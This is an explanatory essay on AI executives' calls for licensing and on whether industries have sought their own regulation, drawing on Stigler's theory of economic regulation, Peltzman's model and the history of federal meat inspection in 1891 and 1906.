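# Industries That Asked to Be Licensed: Radio, Airlines and Other Precedents in the Argument over AI Regulation

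## The claim that companies never ask to be regulated

Since 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have several times asked the United States government to regulate the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Some politicians have treated the request as new. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall people from large corporations coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". In September 2026 Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff and mayor of Chicago, wrote on social media that the last time a chief executive or an industry at large had "asked to be regulated" was "never", according to PJ Media, a conservative commentary site.

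AI executives asked for different things in 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a new federal agency that would license AI work above a set level of capability and could revoke licences, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, proposed that the major developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. He also asked Congress to require transparency and audits, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), counted Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI among the technology leaders seeking more government oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission,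 disagreed that Amodei was asking for regulation. In *Slippery slop*, she read his plan as self-policing with an antitrust exemption.

Critics answered by naming industries that had asked to be regulated. Carney (2026) replied to Emanuel in the headline *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*. PJ Media named the nineteenth-century railroads, taxi medallions and the licensed professions. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* added the Chicago meatpackers, and The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* added the airlines and the cigarette maker Philip Morris.

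A single sound example from that list would make "never" false. The claim also affects how legislators interpret a company's request for regulation. If companies never ask for rules, one that does has presumably seen something alarming, and legislators have some reason to take its warning at face value. The request loses that value as a signal if companies ask often and usually profit. Durbin seems to have noticed the puzzle, since he went on to ask the IBM witness to explain "the difference in thinking from the past and now".

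### Licences, incumbents, rents and capture

A licence, such as a driving licence, is permission to do something that is otherwise illegal, and the authority that grants it can refuse or withdraw it. Two milder arrangements are easily mistaken for licensing in political debate. Registration only requires a firm to tell the government who it is and what it is doing. A product standard lets anyone make a product as long as it meets the specification. Senator Lindsey Graham gave examples of both licensing and standards at the 2023 hearing. He said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it, while a ladder maker works to standards and faces a lawsuit if the ladder fails. Bartz and Dastin, in *OpenAI chief goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI*, reported for Reuters that Altman's written testimony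 advocated licensing or registration, which leaves largely open how much power the agency would hold.

Even true licences differ in what the authority must decide before granting them. Under entry licensing, the state decides whether another competitor is needed, so it can refuse a fully qualified applicant. A town that allows only 100 taxis, for example, will turn away the next driver to apply, even one with a spotless record and a new car. Under safety certification, the state must admit anyone who meets a technical standard, with no limit on numbers. Driving tests work this way, since a competent learner passes no matter how many drivers are already on the roads. Altman's answers to the senators sound closer to certification because they focused on independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, though he and Graham both used the word "license".

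Certification can still reduce competition. A $1 million audit costs a company with $1 billion in yearly sales 0.1 per cent of its revenue, but costs a startup with $5 million in sales 20 per cent. Townhall makes this objection to AI audits, and Bartz and Dastin reported in 2023 that technology experts feared licences would crowd out smaller players. Altman replied at the hearing that licensing should apply only above a threshold, with startups, individual researchers and open-source developers under a different framework. Whether or not a threshold would work, certification differs from a cap on taxi numbers because a newcomer can enter the market by raising the money for an audit, while the cap keeps out an extra taxi driver however much he spends on a better car.

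Incumbents are firms or practitioners, of any size, that are already in the market when a rule takes effect. The drivers who hold permits when the town imposes its cap are incumbents, even those who own only one taxi, while a multinational that hopes to start a taxi service next year is a newcomer.

Suppose a driver would earn $40,000 a year if anyone could drive a taxi, but earns $55,000 under the cap because passengers have fewer cars to choose from and pay more. Economists call the extra $15,000 a rent, meaning income above what he would earn in a competitive market. If drivers may sell their permits, the buyer pays for that extra income in advance. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $15,000 a year forever is worth 15,000 ÷ 0.05, or $300,000. A driver who received his permit free can sell it and keep the whole $300,000. A driver who borrows to buy it from him pays $15,000 a year in interest,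 takes home the ordinary $40,000, and loses the $300,000 he paid if the town lifts the cap. He will therefore fight to keep the cap even though he never profited from it, so such rules can easily outlast the people who asked for them.

Writers on AI use the last of the terms, regulatory capture, in more than one sense. Townhall uses it for a company that cannot repeal a law and so takes control of the officials who enforce it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the word is wrong for AI because big business created the rules and has no need to capture them. Here, regulatory capture covers both situations and means regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense, whether from the start or by later drift. The town's taxi cap was capture from the start if the drivers' association drafted it to keep fares up. It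 became capture by drift if the council imposed it to relieve congestion and, ten years later, a board of permit holders refuses to raise it although the traffic has eased.

### The questions for each case

The historical cases differ widely in period and in kind of business, so it helps to ask the same things of all of them:

1. Who asked for the rules, and when?
2. Did they begin the push for the law, or join one already under way?
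3. What did the legislature or agency enact?
4. Who gained afterwards?
5. What would have happened without the law?

An industry seldom has one settled view, so it matters which companies asked for regulation and when. The two companies on the panel disagreed at the hearing that impressed Durbin. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI but no regulation of the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said "I don't think so", and conceded only that some tools might need a licence.

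OpenAI's position also changed. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, and Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that he and executives from Microsoft and two other companies pressed for minimal regulation. By July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had joined Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in arguing in writing that frontier AI needed regulation. By October he was recommending a "lighter touch regulatory stance", in an interview that L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) cites with some scorn. Anyone can therefore show that OpenAI asked for regulation, or that it resisted, by choosing statements from the right date. It is also tempting to select evidence this way for industries whose records are a century old and much less complete.

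Establishing that a company began the push for a law is harder than establishing that it testified in favour. Regulation tends to arrive long after the harm. The L.A. Times column gives the example of black lung, the coal miners' disease, which was known by the middle of the nineteenth century, although federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. By the time a company supports a law, other people have usually been demanding one for years, and the company may simply be trying to avoid a worse bill. Reshaping a hostile bill that is likely to pass is defensive lobbying, which is different from asking for regulation in the first place. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the AI companies are doing something similar. She argues in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear has made it untenable for them to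 oppose every rule, and that their next best move is to get into "the driver's seat". If she is right, the companies are acting out of self-interest, but their support is no evidence that they wanted a law to exist.

The law then has to be compared with the request, because industries do not always get what they ask for and sometimes get nothing. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and more than three years later Congress had not created one. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but the Associated Press found little follow-up. Where a law passed, the clauses that matter most to competitors may be dull ones about who pays the inspectors, who is exempt, and who sits on the board.

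Finding out who gained requires looking at prices, profits and the number of new firms, and at deaths and injuries where the law promised safety. But an economist who surveyed the taxi permit holders twenty years after the cap might find them all earning ordinary incomes and conclude that nobody had profited, even though the profit had gone to drivers who had sold their permits and retired.

It is also hard to say what the law itself caused. Suppose fares in the town rose by 20 per cent after the cap, while fares in a neighbouring town without a cap rose by 15 per cent. The cap then accounts for about five points of the increase, but only if the towns were otherwise alike. A national law covers every town, so researchers have to rely on weaker comparisons between states, between years, or between covered and exempt firms. The answers to the fifth question are therefore nearly always the least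 secure.

### What an industry's support proves

An industry's support for a law is only weak evidence that the law was made to benefit the industry, because companies have reasons to support laws besides keeping competitors out. Montgomery told Durbin that IBM had been asking for this kind of regulation for years, since customers will not buy a technology they do not trust. A rule that gives buyers confidence can benefit both honest sellers and the public, and such a law is not capture, which requires that the public lose. Companies may also prefer one rule to many. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman and Montgomery, pointed out that no developer wants to train a separate version of an expensive model for each of 190 countries.

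An industry's support for a law is, by itself, weak evidence that the law was made for the industry's benefit, as some invented figures show. Suppose an industry backs 90 per cent of the laws made for its own benefit and 60 per cent of the laws made for the public's, and a reader initially thinks a given law is equally likely to be either kind. Learning that the industry backed the law raises the probability that it was made for the industry from 50 per cent to 60. Now suppose the industry also insisted on a clause that shuts out newcomers and does nothing for safety, and such clauses appear in 60 per cent of laws made for an industry and 10 per cent of laws made for the public. Learning of the clause alone would raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 86. The economist George Stigler held that industries as a rule obtain regulation for their own benefit. A reader who agrees with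 him would start well above 50 per cent in either calculation, and much of the critics' confidence comes from starting there.

It is harder to justify concluding that the danger is false because the company warning of it stands to gain. The American Conservative draws that conclusion when it says that "florid scaremongering" always comes before such laws. But whether an AI model can help someone create a new biological agent, one of the thresholds Altman suggested for licensing, depends on the model, not on OpenAI's commercial interest. That interest is a good reason to discount Altman's testimony and look for other witnesses.

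Marcus also supported regulation at the 2023 Senate hearing, though he was not there to help OpenAI. He had founded AI companies himself, so he was not a complete outsider, but he told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'" and asked why anyone should. When Graham asked whether he too wanted a dedicated agency, he answered "Absolutely". He also proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

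Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, made a similar argument in September 2026. In Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*, Greer conceded that the executives' warnings deserved attention but objected to letting the executives write the safeguards. Greer wanted Congress to act on the advice of independent experts and the communities that AI affects most.

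## Stigler's economic theory of regulation

For much of the twentieth century, most economists explained regulation as a remedy for market failures. A factory that fouls a river harms people who never buy its goods, and a town's only power company can charge too much, so the government steps in. George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who later won the Nobel Prize, came to doubt this account after he and Claire Friedland studied electricity prices and found no evidence that regulation had lowered them. As Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in the anniversary essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Stigler then asked why regulation exists and lasts if it fails to do what legislators created it to do.

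In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler wrote that regulation "may be actively sought by an industry, or it may be thrust upon it". He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and "is designed and operated ...". He accepted that some regulations clearly burden the industry they cover, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he thought these were exceptions that the same theory could explain.

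Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, objected in ProMarket in 2021 that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" sounds like an iron law, which a few counterexamples would disprove. Stigler probably meant something looser, since he wrote in the same paper that a large industry cannot always get what it wants. If so, a single law that hurt the industry it covered would be only weak evidence against his theory, but it is unclear how many such laws would disprove it.

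### What the state can give an industry

Stigler started from the power to coerce, the one thing a government has that even the richest company lacks. A government can tax people against their will and forbid them to do what they would otherwise do. If a town's bakers agree to keep out a new baker, they cannot stop her from opening a shop unless the town makes it a crime to bake without a licence.

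Stigler listed four benefits that an industry may seek from the state. The most obvious is a cash subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, whether or not they carried mail. But cash attracts new firms, which take a share of it. If a government pays $100 million a year to ten equal firms, each receives $10 million, but if ten more enter, each receives only $5 million.

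Stigler used this point to explain the oil import quotas of his day. By his figures, they cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with everyone who later built a refinery, which quotas let them avoid.

An industry will therefore usually prefer the second benefit, control over the entry of new rivals. Stigler hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will seek it. In the United States, carriers such as airlines and trucking companies needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity to enter a market, and applicants had to show that the public needed the new service. Stigler thought this requirement far more effective than anything firms could do privately, such as holding prices down to make entry unattractive.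 He reported that a federal agency had used its power over deposit insurance to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 per cent.

The banking figure came from Sam Peltzman, who had worked on the question as Stigler's doctoral student, when Stigler still believed that regulation had little effect. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes Peltzman's recollection that Stigler read his early results and told him to come back in six months "with the right answer". Peltzman never found a different answer, and Stigler eventually relented.

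The third benefit is power over substitutes, which compete with an industry's product, and complements, which people buy along with it. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Building unions have used construction codes to keep out materials that save labour.

The fourth is price-fixing. Keeping newcomers out does not stop the existing firms from undercutting each other, and a trucking company with one licence can put more trucks on the road. Only a legal minimum price will then keep profits above the competitive level.

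No industry gets these benefits in exactly the form it would choose. Hearings and reviews cause delay, and outsiders gain a say in the industry's affairs. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market, because their owners and workers vote. When the government first shared out the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Stigler's theory therefore does not imply that the biggest company in an industry gains the most from regulation.

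### Why the smaller group often wins

The oil quotas hurt far more people than they helped, and Stigler agreed that an informed public voting on them directly would have thrown them out. He explained their survival by how much each person stood to gain or lose. The $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. A driver who spent a week studying oil policy would give up more than $25 worth of time and still have only one vote. If 250 refining companies had shared the industry's $2.5 billion gain, each would have received $10 million on average, more than enough to hire a lobbyist.

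Elections do little to correct this, because people vote for candidates rather than individual policies. Someone who dislikes the oil quota may still vote for its sponsor because she agrees with him about schools. But a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will have all ten working to replace him. Stigler doubted that anyone could stay in office on the votes of people who objected to oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, since few of them feel strongly enough about any of these to vote on it.

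In return, the industry has to supply what Stigler called "the two things a party needs: votes and resources". Resources include campaign contributions, a businessman's time as head of a fund-raising committee, and jobs for party workers. Stigler also suspected that legislative leaders received much of their reward outside politics. He suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can properly hire a congressman's law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. He gave no evidence for this conjecture.

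Industries have trouble organising too. A company benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each is tempted to let the others pay. The problem is presumably milder where a few firms dominate, though Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. An industry is also less likely to get the regulation it wants when its customers can organise against it. Millions of people who each need an occasional haircut will not fight the licensing of barbers, but if a few companies employed everyone in a small trade, they would probably oppose licensing it.

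Much of this was already familiar. The economist Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why small groups organise more easily than large ones, and historians and political scientists, among them Gabriel Kolko, had described industries that used regulation for their own ends. Stigler's contribution was to treat regulation as a product with a supply and a demand, which made complaints about weak-willed officials seem irrelevant. Many economists criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, for favouring them. To Stigler this was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought the commissioners would behave differently only if their political support came from elsewhere.

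### The two tests

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law, the first of which was weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every state had a limit, but the limits differed widely. A four-wheel truck could weigh 33,600 pounds in New York but only 18,000 in Kentucky. Trucks had recently begun to take freight from the railroads. Stigler expected farmers who owned trucks to want high limits and railroads to want low ones, especially where the railroads' hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. He expected the public to accept heavier trucks where the roads could bear them.

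He then ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each of several factors while the others stay the same. His factors were the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, the average distance freight travelled by rail, and the percentage of a state's highways with a high-quality surface. All three were related to truck weight limits in the direction he expected. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks.

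The three factors together accounted for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limit but only a quarter in the six-wheel limit. Stigler described all three as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce so strong a relationship. He was wrong about the six-wheel limit, where the estimate for roads was not significant because it was only 1.15 times its standard error and the usual threshold is about 2.

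Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, credit the political scientist Daniel Carpenter with an alternative explanation for this result, based on safety. In thinly populated states, freight travels further by rail and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have set much the same weight limits as one that obeyed the railroads.

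The truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain as a way to protect roads. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, even though it would do the same damage to the road in either case.

Even if the railroads did write the limits, the regulated industry was trucking, and the limits hurt it. The test therefore supports the general idea that organised interests shape regulation, but it is not an example of an industry obtaining its own regulation.

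The second test comes closer to that. Stigler took 11 occupations, from physicians to beauticians, and recorded the year each state first regulated entry to them. If practitioners obtained these laws through political strength, states should have licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger, or more concentrated in big cities where its members could organise. He measured size as a share of the state's labour force, and concentration as the share of practitioners living in cities of over 100,000 people (50,000 for the earliest data).

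With two factors for each of 11 occupations, Stigler had 22 estimates. Nine were significant, by a fairly lenient standard, and all nine had the sign he expected. Several of the other 13 had the opposite sign. The two factors accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between states for embalmers and about a third for veterinarians, the best case. When he pooled the occupations, only concentration in cities mattered. He called the results "not robust".

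Stigler blamed crude data for the weak results, with some reason. For instance, he measured barbers in 1930, although 14 states already licensed them by 1910. He also found that states with a lot of livestock licensed veterinarians later, as one would expect if farmers had organised against the expense. When he compared whole occupations in 1960, people in the licensed ones had higher incomes and worked less often for businesses, which have a motive to oppose licensing. He claimed only "a modicum of additional support" from this comparison.

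The public-interest explanation also fits the licensing results. A newcomer to a large city doesn't know which dentists are careless, as a villager would, so a legislature trying to protect patients would also have acted first in urban states. Stigler's two tests are compatible with his theory, but neither could distinguish it from the public-interest theory he wanted to replace. Richard Posner, a sympathetic legal scholar, reached a similar judgment in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974). He called the economists' version of capture the most promising, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

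Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, asked for a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, and show that the policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. A correlation between rail hauls and truck weights does not meet this standard. The Texas rule comes closer, but the case would still need evidence of what the railroads did to obtain it. The standard is hard to meet for events a century old, so a charge of capture that fails it may be unproven rather than false.

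### Peltzman's regulator has two groups to please

In Stigler's theory, the political process works rather like an auction in which one group wins the right to tax everyone else. Peltzman (1976) turned this account into a mathematical model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* and concluded instead that no single group takes everything. Peltzman reported that Stigler had come to the same conclusion at the same time.

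In the model a regulator sets the price of a good and wants as much political support as possible. Support, M, falls as the price p rises, because consumers object, and it increases with the industry's profit π. Profit itself depends on the price. The regulator does best at the price where

M<sub>π</sub> × f<sub>p</sub> = −M<sub>p</sub>

Here f<sub>p</sub> is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, M<sub>π</sub> is the support each extra dollar of profit brings, and −M<sub>p</sub> is the support the higher price loses among consumers. The regulator raises the price until the next small rise would lose as much support as it gained.

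A monopolist would charge more than the regulator would allow. Suppose a good costs $10 to make, and an industry sells 10,000 units at $20, for a profit of $100,000. Each $1 cut in price adds 1,000 sales, and each $1 increase loses 1,000. The most profitable price is $20, because profit falls to $99,000 at either $19 (11,000 units at $9 each) or $21 (9,000 units at $11 each). But cutting the price to $19 costs the industry only $1,000 and saves existing customers $10,000. A regulator who stood to lose any support from angry customers would therefore set a price below $20.

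A cartel run by the government should therefore earn less than a perfectly organised private one. Peltzman also expected regulators to favour producers in a depression and consumers when business is growing. He saw a hint of this in Stigler and Friedland's electricity study, whose estimates implied that regulation had no effect on rates in 1912 but had lowered them by about 10 per cent in 1937. The model might also explain why governments regulate both natural monopolies, such as telephones, and highly competitive trades, such as taxis, since regulators gain the most support by moving a price that starts at the monopoly or competitive level.

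This realism makes the theory harder to refute. Almost any price between cost and the monopoly level fits the model, unless one knows how much weight the regulator gives to each side. Peltzman recognised that the basic analysis could not show whether the outcome would lie close to one extreme or far from both, and he instead predicted how prices would change with costs and demand. Under the model, some benefit to consumers in a historical case does not rule out capture, nor does an industry's failure to get everything it asked for.

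### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler and Peltzman wrote little about people who support a law because they think it is right. The economist Bruce Yandle met such people in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach officials some elementary economics, but many already knew it. He was more surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

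Yandle's explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, has become better known than most of the theory's mathematics. His example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such a law on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Officials are content as well, because they can easily check whether a bar is closed.

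The two groups need not meet or even like each other. The Baptists give legislators a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers have money to support it. Yandle thought such lobbying succeeds most often when it can be attached to a real public concern, so the story is of limited use for discrediting a law. Alcohol does harm people, and a Sunday closing law might reduce that harm even though bootleggers profit from it.

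The story also does not predict which side will have more influence over the details, or how often such alliances form. Yandle himself called the idea a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

### Where the theory fits, and where it does not

Events counted against Stigler's thesis within a few years. Congress removed many of the controls on entry and prices that he had cited, including those in airlines, even though the protected firms often wanted to keep them. During the 1970s it also passed many environmental and safety laws that industry had opposed.

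In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers on an early deregulation plan, which aimed to bring more competition to railroads and trucking. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and the companies that shipped goods, which stood to gain, did very little to support it. The Republican leader in the House of Representatives then told the planners that most of the 435 members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan went no further.

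This episode fits Stigler's theory well. But the Republican leader was Gerald Ford, who as president a few years later made the same reform his economic advisers' highest priority. Congress later enacted all of it. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman attributed the change to inflation, which made falling freight prices politically valuable, and to the billions Congress was spending on a bankrupt railroad. The truckers' interest in the old rules had not changed. He concluded that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

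He therefore divided Stigler's thesis in two. The claim that industries acquire regulation is frequently false, because an industry often resists a new regulation, perhaps in most cases. The claim about how regulation operates holds up much better, because once the agency exists, the industry has more reason than anyone else to learn how it works and to press its case there.

Stigler's theory is also a better guide to entry licensing than to safety certification. In a 2022 essay quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman accepted that the theory fits trucking regulation and occupational licensing. But he wrote that rules on pollution, worker safety, pensions and consumer products typically covered many industries at once, and that those industries invariably resisted them. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog, suggests more generally that capture is more likely where an agency sets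 prices and conditions of entry. A plausible reason is that limits on entry give existing firms extra profits to share, while limits on pollution only raise costs for most of them.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can benefit from a regulation that raises its own costs if the regulation hurts a competitor more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Stigler came close to the idea when he predicted that limits on the selling expenses of mutual funds would slow the growth of small funds and save large ones money. Lancieri and colleagues mention a more recent example, Hewlett-Packard's campaign for stricter environmental controls. Peltzman has noted that drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010 burden small firms more than large ones, even if they do good on balance.

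Suppose a new rule costs every company in an industry $2 million a year, whatever its size, and that before the rule each company earns a profit of 8 per cent of its revenue. The last column adds an exemption for companies with revenue below $50 million.

| Company | Revenue | Profit before the rule | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit after the rule | Cost share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
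| Large | $2 billion | $160 million | 0.1% | $158 million | 0.1% |
| Medium | $60 million | $4.8 million | 3.3% | $2.8 million | 3.3% |
| Small | $20 million | $1.6 million | 10% | Loss of $0.4 million | 0% |

Without the exemption, the small company has to raise its prices, find savings or close. The large company can easily absorb the expense, but it is still $2 million worse off, so it needs a further reason to support the rule. At 8 per cent profit, it has to win $25 million in new sales to recover the money. If only one small company closes, with revenue of $20 million, the large company loses money even if it takes over every customer. If 20 such companies close and it picks up a quarter of their combined $400 million in sales, it earns an extra $8 million, for a net gain of $6 million. Supporting the rule therefore makes most sense in an industry with many small competitors, or where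 one of them might grow into a serious threat.

The exemption removes the cost for the small company and turns the rule into a slight disadvantage for the large one, but the medium-sized company still pays 3.3 per cent of its revenue. It also makes growth less attractive for companies just below the threshold. A company with revenue of $49 million earns about $3.9 million, but if it grows to $51 million it must pay the $2 million, and its profit falls to about $2.1 million. Its revenue would have to reach about $74 million for it to earn $3.9 million again. An exemption of this sort protects the smallest firms, and it also partly protects the largest from firms that would otherwise catch up. A charge that rose gradually with revenue would avoid the sudden drop in profit.

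Some companies support a costly rule because they would rather face one rule than many, as Marcus pointed out at the 2023 hearing, and not because they want to hurt their rivals. AEI's *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024) gives this as the likely reason why Meta, the owner of Facebook, supports federal rules on children's apps. The two motives are hard to tell apart from a company's public statements, but a company that hopes to drive out small competitors should have a much stronger reason to oppose exempting them than one that only wants legal certainty, which loses little if they escape the rule. Opposition to an exemption is still not conclusive, because a small firm's product can be as dangerous as a large firm's, and a company may sincerely object for that reason.

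## The Chicago meatpackers and federal inspection, 1891 and 1906

In June 1906 Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act, which required federal inspection of all meat sold across state lines or abroad. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had horrified readers four months earlier with its account of the Chicago slaughterhouses, and historians long treated the act as the public's victory over the big meatpackers. People who cite the act as an argument against AI licensing say the big packers wanted it because it hurt their small competitors. The historian Gabriel Kolko did most to establish this version in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963). He pointed out that the campaign for federal inspection began at least twenty years before the novel, and that its main cause was a dispute over exports.

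### The export bans and the Act of 1891

In the 1870s and 1880s three Chicago firms, Armour, Swift and Morris, changed how Americans ate meat. They slaughtered cattle on a disassembly line, where 157 men did 78 different jobs and finished a cow in 35 minutes instead of nine hours. They then shipped the beef east in refrigerated railcars. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) reports that American meat exports rose from $21 million in 1870 to $134 million in 1881. Critics called the three firms the Beef Trust, though the firms never formed a legal trust and sold as much pork as beef.

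European governments then began to shut out American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked pork. Kolko dates Italy's action to 1879, France's to 1881 and Germany's to 1883. American meat exports fell by about half in 1882, to $69 million. Newman thinks the governments mainly wanted to protect their own farmers, and he notes that the parts of Germany without compulsory inspection had a death toll from trichinosis similar to that of the United States. But he accepts that the packers sold infected pork.

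The packers were slow to ask for inspection because asking might seem to admit that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds once they saw they could present it as an extra guarantee. In 1883 Philip Armour invited a government scientist to examine hogs at his plant, and in 1884 the packers' lobbyist, Emery Storrs, proposed a voluntary inspection of exports that the packers would pay for. Yet that same year Storrs and Nelson Morris fought a bill to create the Bureau of Animal Industry, a federal agency to control livestock disease. They won exemptions for Texas fever, which ticks spread among cattle, but Congress still created the bureau. The European bans remained, and by 1889 exports were down to $59 million.

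The packers also faced opposition at home from local butchers, who were losing business to refrigerated beef and told the public that it was diseased. In 1889 the butchers asked twenty state legislatures to require that inspectors see the animals alive, even when the meat came from another state. Such a rule would have ended the trade in Chicago beef, because the cattle were slaughtered in Illinois before the meat was shipped. Armour fought it in court. With a federal stamp, the packers could answer both the butchers and the Europeans, and by then they wanted taxpayers to pay for it.

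The packers still objected to the details. An 1890 Senate bill would have required inspection at the port of export and 60 days in salt for salted meat. Armour sent a former state senator, William Campbell, to lobby congressmen, who agreed to inspection at the Chicago plants and limited the salted-meat inspection to exports bound for countries that insisted on it. Congress passed the bill in August, but the main European bans remained because the law did not provide for inspecting the animals at slaughter.

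The Meat Inspection Act of March 1891 closed that gap. The government would pay for inspectors to examine export animals before and after slaughter. According to Newman, packers could also choose to have meat inspected for sale in other states. Philip Armour made it known in the Chicago press that his company did not object.

Exports recovered to $114 million by 1900. By the mid-1890s federal inspectors examined 76 per cent of the beef and 52 per cent of the pork intended for export or sale in other states. The bureau spent most of its money on the large plants, and the Chicago packers could charge slightly more for meat with the government's mark. According to Kolko, inspectors covered 73 per cent of the big packers' entire American slaughter by 1904, while most small packers still had no federal inspection.

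Inspection also cost the packers money. When an inspector condemned a diseased animal, the packer lost its value, while a small firm without an inspector could sell the same animal. The big packers responded by secretly selling condemned meat to Americans, and in 1895 Congress set penalties for the practice. Kolko's argument that packers had learned it did not pay to poison their customers is only partly right, because a packer's concern for his reputation protects customers only if they can find out what they have eaten.

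### *The Jungle* and the House bill

Sinclair, a socialist, went to Chicago in 1904 to write about the workers rather than the meat. He wrote that he had meant to touch readers' hearts but had hit them "in the stomach." By one estimate, more than a million people had read the novel by the end of 1906, and meat sales fell.

The book's accuracy is hard to judge. The Bureau of Animal Industry accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation, but it was hardly neutral, because he had accused its inspectors of overlooking diseased animals. President Theodore Roosevelt also sent two officials, Charles Neill and James Reynolds, who reported rotten tables and workers spitting on floors where meat lay. Neither knew much about slaughterhouses, and the packers replied that the two men had mistaken ordinary blood and offal for dirt.

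Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana got a bill through the Senate on 25 May 1906. It made inspection compulsory for meat sold across state lines, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules, required dates on canned meat, and charged the packers for inspection. According to Kolko, the big packers accepted all of it except the dates and the charge.

The packers had two allies on the House Committee on Agriculture: its chairman, James Wadsworth of New York, and William Lorimer of Chicago. Wadsworth and Lorimer worked with Louis Swift and with Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co., on a substitute under which taxpayers would pay for inspection. At the committee's hearings in June, Wilson said the packers had "no objection" to as many inspectors as the government wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller companies "have no losses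 for condemnation", which gave them "a tremendous advantage". The Senate reluctantly accepted the House version in late June, around the time Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act.

Free inspection may not have been bad for small packers. If each plant had to pay for its own inspector, the charge would have burdened small plants most, so a large packer who wanted only to ruin them might have welcomed it. Wilson was instead asking for a taxpayer subsidy, which small packers could share as long as the government hired enough inspectors for everyone.

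Wilson's wish to extend inspection to small packers looks more like an attack on competitors. But a condemned cow costs a small packer about as much as it costs a large one, so in that respect he was asking for an equal burden. The sanitary rules were a greater threat to small firms because they could force a packer to rebuild his plant.

### Kolko's thesis, in meat and in railroads

Kolko made meat inspection part of a larger argument about the years from 1900 to 1916, the core of the Progressive Era. He argued that big companies had tried to control their markets through mergers and had failed, because new competitors kept appearing. They then turned to federal regulation to make their profits more predictable and to bring small rivals under control. A national law could also shield them from state legislatures, which he thought were more radical. He wrote that movements for regulation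 were "usually initiated by the dominant businesses to be regulated". Most historians assumed instead that Washington had begun to regulate business because monopolies were crushing competition.

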